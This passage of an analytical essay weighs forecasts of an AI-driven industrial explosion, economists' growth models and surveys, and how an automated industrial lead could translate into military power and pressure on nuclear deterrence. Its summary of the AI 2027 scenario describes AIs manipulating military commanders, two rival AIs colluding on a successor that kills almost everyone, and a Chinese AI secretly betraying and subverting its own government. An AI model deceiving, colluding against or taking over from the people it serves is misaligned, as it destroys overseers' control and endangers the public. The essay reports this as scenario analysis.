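| Nanotechnology | A doubling every few days or weeks | Learning curves; the growth of animal populations |

In the first stage, which needs no robots, AI systems direct manual workers in real time, as in *AI 2027*, and reorganise the factories around them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a roughly tenfold gain, rounded down from 12, by multiplying factors of 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who switch to manual jobs. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* says this could happen within a few years.

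A tenfold increase seems too high. The factor of 3 comes from the gap between average firms and the top ones, but much of that gap reflects things like location and pricing, which firms can't copy by following advice. Binder's series assumes AI could close only about a third of the gap between average and top plants, a gain of little more than 10%. Even perfectly directed workers need machines, materials and power. Moving American industry to wartime hours raises its potential growth rate by about 40%, which suggests that existing equipment could support a moderate increase in output, but far less than a tenfold one.

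For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar note that American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce as much value as they are worth. Doubling would take less time, because new factories would start contributing before the two years were up. With continuous reinvestment, it would take about 17 months, ignoring wear and tear. Davidson and Hadshar then allow for night shifts and better management and estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

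In Forethought's other method, a robot produces six times as much as a manual worker on $40,000 a year, because it works three times the hours at twice the average pace. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in five months. Adding the cost of new factories and subtracting the cost of human engineers again gives about a year. Forethought rightly puts less weight on this method. The value of a robot's work depends on human wages, which would fall as robots became common. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy around it takes about a year to double because most of that economy's capital isn't robots.

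Both research efforts estimate a doubling time of about a year, but they are not fully independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit the factory method to earlier work by Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for Binder's project. By comparison, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong, and the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

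The third stage depends on technology improving as production grows. If robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. Across industries, costs have typically halved after one to ten doublings of production, and for the economy as a whole it takes about three. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of robots to double after every one to five doublings in their number. If it doubles after every three, and the first doubling takes one year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings follow.

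That curve has the same weakness as the superexponential one in the original *AI 2027* model, because it goes to infinity on a fixed date unless something stops it. Davidson and Hadshar use the sunlight reaching the Earth as the limit. If robots needed 100 watts each, like a human body, 5% of that sunlight could power 10¹⁴ of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoids built so far, or 30 doublings, enough to cut the doubling time from a year to about nine hours. If it took five doublings to halve the doubling time instead of three, it would still fall to about six days.

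The 30 doublings are counted from a starting stock of fewer than 100,000 humanoids. Mines, power stations and machine tools have to multiply as well, but the world has been building those for more than a century. Humanity already uses about 20 trillion watts, so the economy as a whole would need only about nine doublings to reach the same 5% of sunlight. If costs halved every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to about six weeks. If they halved every five, it would fall to three or four months. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some types of capital may improve more slowly than robots and hold back the rest.

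They also look to biology to see what is physically possible. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, and rats can do it in about six weeks. One commenter in the forum discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* imagined going straight to this stage by breeding huge numbers of fly-like biological machines and merging them into larger ones that could build mines and factories. But flies multiply that fast only in ideal conditions, with ready-made food, and they produce only more flies. A machine that can reproduce an industrial economy has to find its own materials and turn them into everything from turbines to computer chips, which no animal does.

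## Deciding between explosive and gradual economic growth

Most economists expect growth far slower than a doubling every year. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how fast US GDP would grow. The median answer was 2.5% a year for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, a rate at which the economy doubles every 28 years. Some economists expect AI to have very little effect. Karger and colleagues cite Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise annual productivity growth by about 0.07 percentage points.

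The forecasts differ partly because they assume different amounts of automation. Binder's growth rates apply to an economy in which machines do every job, while in many economists' models AI does only some desk work. Even when both sides assume very capable AI, their forecasts still differ widely, depending on how much the remaining human work slows the rest of the economy and how quickly businesses adopt AI. Binder also measures physical output, while economists usually measure GDP.

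### How much the remaining human work limits output

Growth models often divide the economy into tasks and use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, so extra bicycle wheels are useless without extra frames. When σ is above 1, an abundance of some tasks can make up for any shortage of others. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, although published estimates fall both below and above 1.

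At 0.5, output is

Y = 1 ÷ Σ(ωᵢ² ÷ yᵢ)

where *yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that gets done and *ωᵢ* is the task's share of spending before automation. If each amount starts out equal to its share, the sum is 1 and so is output. Suppose machines then take over a share *a* of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them, while people do the same amount of everything else as before. The terms for the automated tasks shrink to zero and the others still add up to 1 − a, so output can't rise above

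1 ÷ (1 − a)

When machines do half of all tasks, output can at most double, however good the machines are, and when they do 95%, it can rise at most 20-fold.

Most of the potential gain therefore comes from the last few tasks. Raising automation from 90% to 95% of tasks doubles the ceiling, just as automating the first 50% does. If it took 20 years to get from 50% to 95%, the ceiling would rise by about 12% a year. For it to double every year, the share of tasks that still needed people would have to halve every year.

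The ceiling also depends heavily on σ. For other values below 1, it is (1 − a) raised to the power σ/(σ − 1). With 95% of tasks automated, output can rise at most 2.7-fold if σ is 0.25 and 8,000-fold if σ is 0.75. Economists can't agree whether σ is above or below 1, so the formula is more useful for explaining why forecasts differ than for choosing between them.

### Where the freed workers go

The formula assumes that people who lose their work to machines contribute nothing afterwards. In practice, many would move to tasks that machines can't do. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the workers freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one.

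This 20, unlike the one in the formula, comes entirely from moving workers, and it holds even if tasks combine in fixed proportions. If σ is 0.5 and the workers also move, the two effects multiply. The table shows the most that output could grow, assuming workers start spread across tasks in proportion to spending and are equally good at all of them.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5, workers stay out of work | Fixed proportions, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers move |
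|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| 95% | 20-fold | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

A 20-fold rise is 4.3 doublings, which would take about five years at a doubling time of 1.2 years and more than nine at 2.2 years. Binder thinks people will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then. That is a guess, but even if it is wrong, being unable to automate one task in 20 wouldn't stop the first several years of an industrial explosion.

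The assumption that anyone can do the remaining work is more doubtful. Korinek and colleagues calculate that when unemployed people from cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) found a job in 2010–2019, only 19% found it outside those occupations. For managers and professionals the figure was about 10%. If the last tasks were maintaining high-voltage equipment or qualifying new aircraft parts, displaced accountants couldn't do them for some years. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of automation and growth, lets its users choose between two extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force for good.

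A bottleneck also limits only the output that depends on it. Binder points out that an industrial economy can grow without automating doctors, lawyers or babysitters, because making steel or machine tools doesn't require them. A sceptic of fast industrial growth therefore has to name tasks in mining, construction or manufacturing that machines will fail to do.

### Why history suggests a slow acceleration

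Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They estimate how much past growth came from automation and use the results to project future growth. In their model, machines improve quickly and people slowly, and automation gradually moves tasks from people to machines. Growth accelerates in their projection, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060.

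In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey accepts this model as an account of past growth but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects a break with the past. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, but companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks, and AI might also improve itself.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that workers' income can rise when machines take over only some tasks, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. This also increases the reward for automating those tasks. How long a bottleneck lasts then depends on whether researchers can remove it when the reward is very large. Past automation is limited evidence about this because it relied on human researchers.

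### What the main growth models predict

For small changes, economists can estimate AI's effect with a simple multiplication, and Acemoglu's work helped establish the approach. Korinek and colleagues write it as

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those done with AI × gain on each

In the middle scenario for 2030, the productivity gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. (The last factor is a logarithm, and 0.45 means 57% more output for the same cost.) GDP rises by more than productivity because higher returns attract more capital. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year would add up to less than 1% over a decade. Binder objects that results like this come from assuming that AI will essentially stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years.

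Korinek and colleagues, in a working paper from Anthropic's in-house institute, run the calculation for three scenarios. They attach no probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity where people use AI | 1.35x | 1.57x | 2.2x |
| AI use that replaces a worker outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
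| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

The extreme scenario adds 20 times as much to GDP as the modest one, even though the first three inputs each differ by at most a factor of three. Economists who disagree only moderately about each input can therefore publish results that look irreconcilable.

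The gain in GDP also depends on the supply of capital. In the extreme scenario, it ranges from 21% if investors respond weakly to higher returns to 43% if they supply any amount of capital at the usual return. The overall unemployment rate understates the change for cognitive workers. Nearly 18% of them are unemployed, and their wages are 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in all other occupations are a third higher. This wage gap would be a strong incentive to build robots.

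But the model assumes that AI affects only cognitive work and that there are no useful robots, which is largely why its projections stop in 2030. It also leaves out much of the feedback between AI and research, so the extreme scenario isn't an upper limit. A forecaster who expects useful robots by 2030 would have to add their effect separately.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the think tank RAND, compares two stylised futures. In one, AI remains a tool that makes people more productive. In the other, AI agents can copy themselves and completely replace people in ordinary work and in research. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of each future for 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges.

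| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| AI as a tool | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| AI as autonomous agents | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Autonomous agents add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that average. At the mean growth rates, the economy with agents would be about twice as large by 2045 as the one with tools. Averaged over all the runs, it is 3.6 times as large. In 2% of the runs, the agents are so few and inefficient that the economy with tools grows faster.

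Growth of 5.8% is surprisingly low for a model with no bottleneck tasks, in which one agent can always replace a person. The number of agents limits growth. Society invests between 0.3% and 10% of GDP in computing hardware, and the number of agents that a given amount of hardware can run varies a thousandfold between simulations. This last input affected the results more than any other, and Sytsma classes it as highly speculative. The 3.8 points therefore largely reflect the range chosen for one unknown number. The model also has no explicit limit on energy and assumes that companies know how to make autonomous AI safe.

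*GATE* calculates the number of AI workers instead of drawing it at random. Investment buys computing power and research on better software and chips, which determine which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available. Output rises, and part of it goes into more AI. The model includes costs for expanding too quickly, and users can add a resource in fixed supply, such as land.

Users also set how strongly human and AI tasks depend on each other and how much computing power full automation requires. Because users choose so many of the assumptions, *GATE* is better for finding out which ones matter than for predicting a growth rate. Its standard version probably makes investment too fast, because it assumes that a single planner who knows the future decides how much to invest. An optional setting makes the planner unsure what the investment will achieve, which could make the planner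 more cautious.

None of these models reaches Binder's growth rates with better office software alone. Once AI can do everything, computing power can replace human labour as the scarce input. The economist Pascual Restrepo analyses growth in such an economy.

### Whether economists doubt the technology or its effects

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average. They first forecast growth, employment and inequality without conditions, then again for three scenarios of how far AI would have progressed by 2030.

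In the slow scenario, AI is an assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14%, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

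| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | All things considered, 2045–49 | If progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The all-things-considered forecast doesn't show whether economists doubt that AI will progress rapidly or that rapid progress would transform growth. Someone who gave explosive growth a 14% chance could still have a median of 2.5%, because a median doesn't depend on how extreme the unlikely outcomes are. The forecasts that assume rapid progress are a better test. If economists doubted only the technology, these forecasts should be very high. Instead, the median rises by one percentage point. Economists do think rapid progress is unlikely, but they mostly doubt that it would transform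 growth.

Karger and colleagues also found that respondents' beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI explained more of their disagreement over long-run outcomes than their beliefs about the pace of AI progress did.

The economists' survey answers are hard to reconcile with the formal models. Growth of 3.5% would leave the economy in 2050 about 25% larger than they otherwise expect. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds more than that by 2030, even though it does less than half of cognitive work and no physical work. Cunningham adds in *Taking AGI Literally* that the survey's rapid scenario describes AI in 2030, so it would have another 20 years to improve by 2050.

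One possible explanation for the modest medians is that rapid progress could also cause disasters. Some economists mentioned war, social collapse or large numbers of people leaving work. But Cunningham notes that if such fears explained the medians, the pessimistic end of the forecasts should be lower with rapid progress. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2030, the 10th percentile was higher with rapid progress (1.2% growth) than overall (0.7%).

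Forecasts were spread widely around the medians. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median economist's 80% range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%, and some AI experts forecast well over 10%. The sample is also small and may be unusual. About 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had tried to recruit. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but it can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to spend eight hours on such a survey.

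### The case for slow diffusion

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarises the survey, reports that the economists compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build.

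The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve in months, but adoption goes only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. It is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take similarly long.

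Binder replies that AI able to do any job would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or railways, since a company can hire a capable engineer without first redesigning its buildings. Generative AI has also spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. In Binder's view, diffusion would delay explosive growth by a few years at most, which is little compared with the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. This is a reasonable answer to whether explosive growth will happen, but it isn't enough for a scenario that gives dates, because a delay of a few years can decide which country is ahead.

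Cunningham tries to show that even very slow diffusion wouldn't hold back growth for long. Suppose potential output doubles every year, but actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year, enough to close half of a fixed gap in 20 years. After five years, potential output is 32 times its original level and actual output is about 2.3 times its original level. Growth in actual output then speeds up until it too doubles every year, about four and a half years behind potential output.

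This calculation assumes much of what it is meant to prove. It assumes that potential output keeps doubling while almost nobody uses it, but in an industrial explosion the machines already at work have to build the new ones, so slow adoption would slow potential output too. It also assumes that adoption can speed up without limit as the gap widens. In the tenth year, the economy would be growing by more than 30 times its original output a year. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations can't change that fast.

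A better reply is that growth doesn't require existing organisations to change. Investors could build automated factories from scratch while existing companies carried on as before. On Binder's figures for the transition, reluctance among nearly all investors would delay the economy's first doubling by only about seven years, if the new factories worked and regulators allowed them. Slow diffusion is a stronger argument against fast growth in hospitals, schools and government than in robot-built industry.

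Current AI adoption is consistent with both explosive and gradual growth. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, were using AI in late 2025. That is fast adoption for such a new technology. But firms that use AI use it for few of their tasks, and Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 AI did only about a tenth of the work it could have done.

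### What current economic data can show

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues described AI's effects on the US labour market as fairly muted so far, despite rapid growth in its use. They note that this fits both a future in which the effects stay small and the early part of a much more extreme one.

Their own numbers show why the data can't yet tell the two apart. In mid-2026, AI could affect about 14% of tasks and did about 10% of the work on them, which is 1.4% of all tasks. Even with the productivity gain from the extreme scenario, the multiplication gives

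0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.45 ≈ 0.4%

That is the total effect on productivity since 2024. Ordinary fluctuations and later revisions to the statistics can easily hide a change of that size, so one good or bad year for productivity is weak evidence about whether growth will be explosive.

Productivity data should help distinguish the scenarios fairly soon. The paper's assumed paths imply a total productivity gain by the start of 2028 of about 2.7% in the extreme scenario and 0.4% in the modest one. Most of the 2.3-percentage-point difference would have to appear within 18 months, in an economy whose productivity normally grows by about 1% a year. If national productivity growth is still ordinary at the end of 2028, the extreme scenario will be very hard to defend. That would not refute Binder's argument, which is about what happens after AI can also do physical work, because AI might not be able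 to do that by then.

Employment data have similar limits. Karger and colleagues review a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Another team found a similar fall in Denmark but saw little connection with whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Other researchers found that the overall mix of occupations had hardly changed and that wages in exposed industries hadn't fallen. Rising unemployment among young programmers would show that AI was replacing some workers, but not that output was about to accelerate, because machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace add little to GDP.

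Investment can be even more misleading. GDP includes spending on a new data centre while it is being built, minus imported chips and equipment, whatever the AI inside it later achieves. A building boom can therefore raise growth for several years without any gain in productivity. The boom is good evidence that investors expect AI to pay off. It also increases the computing power available for automation, which is why it is an early stage of faster growth in models such as *GATE*. But many investors who spent heavily on railways and fibre-optic cables lost their money.

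### Why GDP may mismeasure an automated economy

Some of the dispute over explosive growth would remain even if everyone agreed on what machines will produce, because GDP weights goods and services by their prices, and automation would change those prices enormously.

Suppose people spend half their income on manufactured goods and half on services that only people can provide. Machines then raise the output of goods 20-fold, while the output of services stays the same. At the original prices, total output has grown 10.5-fold. But if σ, the elasticity of substitution between goods and services, is 0.5, the price of goods relative to services falls to 1/400 of its original level, and at the new prices total output has grown by less than 5%. American statisticians deal with this discrepancy by continually updating the price weights. If the change happened gradually, GDP would grow about 1.9-fold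 by their method.

A weak-links economist who predicts that GDP will less than double and an engineer who predicts 20 times as many goods could therefore both be right. The GDP figure is lower because people in this example gain little from more goods when they can't get more services. But Binder argues that physical output is the better guide to the stakes, because military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built.

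GDP also leaves out most of what people do for themselves without payment, so Korinek and colleagues put no value on AI's use at home. A family that replaces a paid tutor with a free AI model lowers measured GDP even if the child learns more. Some of the survey respondents who forecast the highest growth thought US GDP might stop being a useful measure because, for instance, it is unclear whether it would include production in space.

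A scenario in which "the economy" doubles every year should therefore specify what doubles. Once goods output in the example has risen 20-fold, goods make up only about 5% of spending. If factories then doubled their output again, GDP would rise by 2.4%.

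## Turning an industrial lead into military power

Military power depends on how much a country can build, regardless of its GDP. Binder notes that war planners funded Leontief's input-output work to learn how fast industry could switch to making weapons. He expects a fully automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. Such an economy would need no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers, so a small country with automated industry could field more firepower than a far more populous country without it.

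These scenarios include three routes to military power: automated factories, AI research that can produce better weapons and plans, and AI that can break into a rival's computers. Each needs its own estimate because they work at different speeds. A new model can start hacking within days, but a new missile has to be tested and needs a production line.

### The military build-up in *AI 2027*

| | Shared story, to October 2027 | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
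|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | China steals an American model in February 2027; American retaliation does little damage | AI offers untraceable attacks on China from November 2027 | Attacks slow China's AI progress by 25% in December 2027 and 40% in February 2028 |
| Weapons and planning | The Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres in August 2027 | Insect-sized drones and new missile interceptors by 2029 | Decades of design progress by May 2028 |
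| Production | None yet | A million robots a month by the end of 2028, with some capacity going to weapons | The Pentagon has first priority for robots in May 2028 |
| End of the rivalry | | A deal between the two sides' AIs in 2029 | A treaty in July 2028, then a coup in China around 2030 |

Cyber operations come first. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows the US government Agent-2, which is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at once. Chinese spies then steal the model in under two hours, copying about 4% of it from each of some 25 servers. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional company leading China's AI effort. By then 40% of China's AI computing power is in a single secure zone, cut off from outside networks, and the attacks fail to do serious damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

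By August, American officials are asking whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead would be enough to leave an opponent defenceless. Chinese hawks want to act against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building hypersonic missiles and preparing for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Agent-5 promises weapons that can resist these threats within a few months. In Beijing, China's AIs make the same argument about the United States. Most of the new industrial capacity goes into building more capacity, but by 2029 the two arsenals include tiny drones that poison infantry, bird-sized drones that hunt the tiny ones, and long-range nuclear missiles that are harder to intercept. Kokotajlo and colleagues give quantities for robots in general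 but not for any of these weapons.

In the slowdown ending, cyber operations slow DeepCent by 25% in December 2027, including the time it loses to precautions such as repeatedly checking its training data for sabotage. By February 2028, American AIs are also disrupting the secure zone's chip supplies, electricity and few human staff. The President rejects a deal and races for an advantage large enough to crush China militarily or bring it down from within. By May, the robot army is much smaller than human armies but has far more advanced technology.

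Neither ending of *AI 2027* contains a war between the United States and China. In the race ending, the two countries' AIs join forces and design a successor that kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, China's AI secretly betrays its own government. It later sabotages the response to mass protests, and a drone-assisted coup succeeds without bloodshed. The decisive event in both endings is an AI changing sides, so *AI 2027* offers little evidence that a larger arsenal could defeat a nuclear power.

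### What a two-year lead is worth

Suppose two countries have industries of equal size, and each doubles its output every *T* years once it has automated. If one starts *L* years earlier, its output relative to the other's is

output ratio = 2^(L/T)

If production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival, which is the figure Binder uses. The ratio then stays fixed unless one country grows faster.

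A doubling time of one year is near the fast end of the estimates for an automated economy. China also starts with more industry than the United States, with somewhat less than twice the manufacturing output by value and somewhat more than twice the electricity output. The table gives American output as a multiple of China's if America automates two years earlier. The last column assumes that Chinese industry starts out twice as large.

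| Growth after automation | Equal start | China starts twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Doubling every 1.2 years | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Doubling every 2.2 years, with people consuming part of the output | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Doubling every 4 years, with a switch to solar power as well | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| First doubling in 4.3 years, later ones in 2.3 | 1.4, rising to 1.8 | 0.7, rising to 0.9 |

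A country that starts at half its rival's size needs a head start of one doubling time to match it. On the more realistic assumptions in the lower rows, a two-year lead wouldn't quite be enough for America to match China. If China automated first, its head start would multiply its existing advantage.

The gap is much wider in humanoid robots, where Chinese companies ship over 30 times as many as everyone else combined. Closing a gap of that size takes five doublings, or nearly four years if each takes nine months. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) also puts the United States far behind China in drones and 3D printing. America could catch up faster by converting car plants, if it could get the precision parts.

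The leads in *AI 2027* are also much shorter than two years. DeepCent is two months behind in September 2027 and, in the race ending, three months behind in November. Even if output doubled every year, a three-month head start would raise American production by only 19%. If China started with twice America's output, America would then have about 60% of China's. The American advantage in the scenario therefore has to come from better weapons, hacking, or AI that makes industry grow faster.

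A short lead could matter more in research than in production. AI 2027 has OpenBrain's AIs making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week in September 2027, so two months at that pace would produce almost nine years' worth. But in the scenario they run into the limits of that generation of AI well before making that much progress, and a country with better algorithms would still have to test its missiles and build the factories to make them.

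Better units can make up for smaller numbers, but they have to be much better. In a simple model of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, an army's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A robot army one-fifth the size of its opponent would need units 25 times as effective to match it. The model fits real battles poorly because terrain, surprise and supplies also matter, but it is still a useful check on scenarios in which a small robot force is supposed to intimidate a large human one.

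### Factories now or weapons now

Industrial output that goes into weapons can't be used to build more factories. Suppose two countries have equal automated industries that could each grow at a rate of 0.6 a year. One puts a quarter of its net output into weapons from the start, which cuts its growth rate to 0.45. The other reinvests everything for three years and makes only weapons in the fourth.

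After four years, the country that waited has made weapons worth six times its original annual output, compared with 2.8 times for the country that armed from the start. But at the end of the third year, the country that waited has no new weapons, while its rival has weapons worth 1.6 times its original annual output.

Waiting is therefore better only if nobody attacks in the meantime, and the country that armed early has a reason to attack before the other side converts its factories. The example understates this danger because it treats conversion as instantaneous. Each month of retooling would leave the country that waited vulnerable for longer. Its existing army and nuclear weapons would protect it until then, as long as they still worked.

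### Why nuclear weapons limit what a lead can buy

Some scenarios end with one state or AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to impose its will on all others. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explain in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A nuclear power deters attack through its second-strike capability, its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force.

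As long as both sides have that capability, Winter-Levy argues, the outcome of a dispute depends less on who has more weapons than on who is willing to run a greater risk of nuclear escalation. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet America has limited leverage over Russia on the matters Russian leaders care about most. If Winter-Levy is right, four times the production wouldn't let one nuclear power dictate another's borders or government. The extra production would matter much more against the many countries without nuclear weapons, and in conflicts too small for anyone to threaten a nuclear response.

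Lalwani lists three ways to take away a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences strong enough to stop whatever survives.

Destroying the arsenal requires finding small submarines in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels further, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because they can't detect each other. AI could help by combining faint evidence from sonar, detectors that sense the magnetic fields of steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes. Underwater drones could patrol the areas between these sensors.

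Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. Most underwater drones have low endurance, and sensors in contested waters would be open to sabotage. The defending navy could also jam signals or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. The US Navy did track Soviet submarines fairly well for parts of the Cold War, but those submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean.

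An attacker also has to find everything at the same time, because a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all ten only 60% of the time. If it also had to destroy 100 mobile launchers, and had a 99% chance against each of the 110 targets, it would destroy everything about one time in three. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since a new sensor might expose every submarine at once, or a single countermeasure might hide them all.

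Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which move often and hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. The trucks are probably easier to find than submarines, since radar works much better on land than underwater, and they are easy to destroy once found.

Nobody can fully test an attack on a command network in advance, so an attacker would risk losing its cities if its malware didn't work everywhere the first time. States have also prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters with the prime minister's orders for that situation, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leadership was dead. But AI could create new weaknesses. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes AI-enabled systems becoming increasingly integrated with nuclear command and control.

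Missile defence has to be almost perfect to matter. Against 200 warheads, a system that stopped 99% of them would let two through on average, and would have only a 13% chance of stopping them all. It would be more useful against the few missiles an enemy had left after a very successful first strike.

### How superintelligence could change the answer

Much of Winter-Levy's case depends on countermeasures, which take time to develop. He cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for 20 years or more. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into a year or two, as the slowdown ending assumes, the leading country might find and exploit a weakness before its rival could respond. Lalwani accepts that such a fast takeoff could change the assessment.

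*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposing case. It argues that a disarming strike has so far been too expensive, but that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leader could then afford radar satellites to find submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the taboo against it.

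The tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. At two American rocket companies, research takes 28–48% of spending and administration 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold saving would also require the remaining production costs to fall by about two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that parts would become cheaper too, citing satellite star trackers that can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

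The required saving depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out a dollar of the other's spending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. Interceptors would have to become ten times cheaper for the two sides to spend equally, but a richer country can afford to spend more than its rival. If interceptors became three times cheaper, the leader would have to spend about $3.30 for each dollar its rival spent on missiles, which it could afford if its output were four times as large. An industrial lead could therefore help undermine deterrence, even though it can't override it directly.

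The plan's physical feasibility is harder to determine. Pimpale notes that laser sensors on satellites can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and that radar can reveal their wakes in some conditions. Both methods give only temporary sightings, so the plan still depends on underwater drones to keep track of each submarine. AI should make those drones more autonomous, but that wouldn't by itself give them more energy to stay at sea.

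Even if the system worked, a leader would have to be willing to trust it. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed complete certainty about where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. The president in *AI 2027* would be right to hesitate, because Agent-5 has its own reasons for frightening the military.

Superintelligence might also get around nuclear deterrence without launching an attack. In the slowdown ending, China's own AI undermines its leaders from inside, so they have missiles but no clear moment to fire them. Keeping AI out of a government's security systems would help, but it would also weaken defences against an enemy that uses AI. Subversion from inside seems a more plausible route to a decisive advantage than finding every submarine, provided governments do give AI that much control.

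### Striking first

A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to act before that happens. Astral Codex Ten compares such a state to a country that hears its enemy will have the first nuclear weapons next year. That country can accept permanent inferiority or try something desperate.

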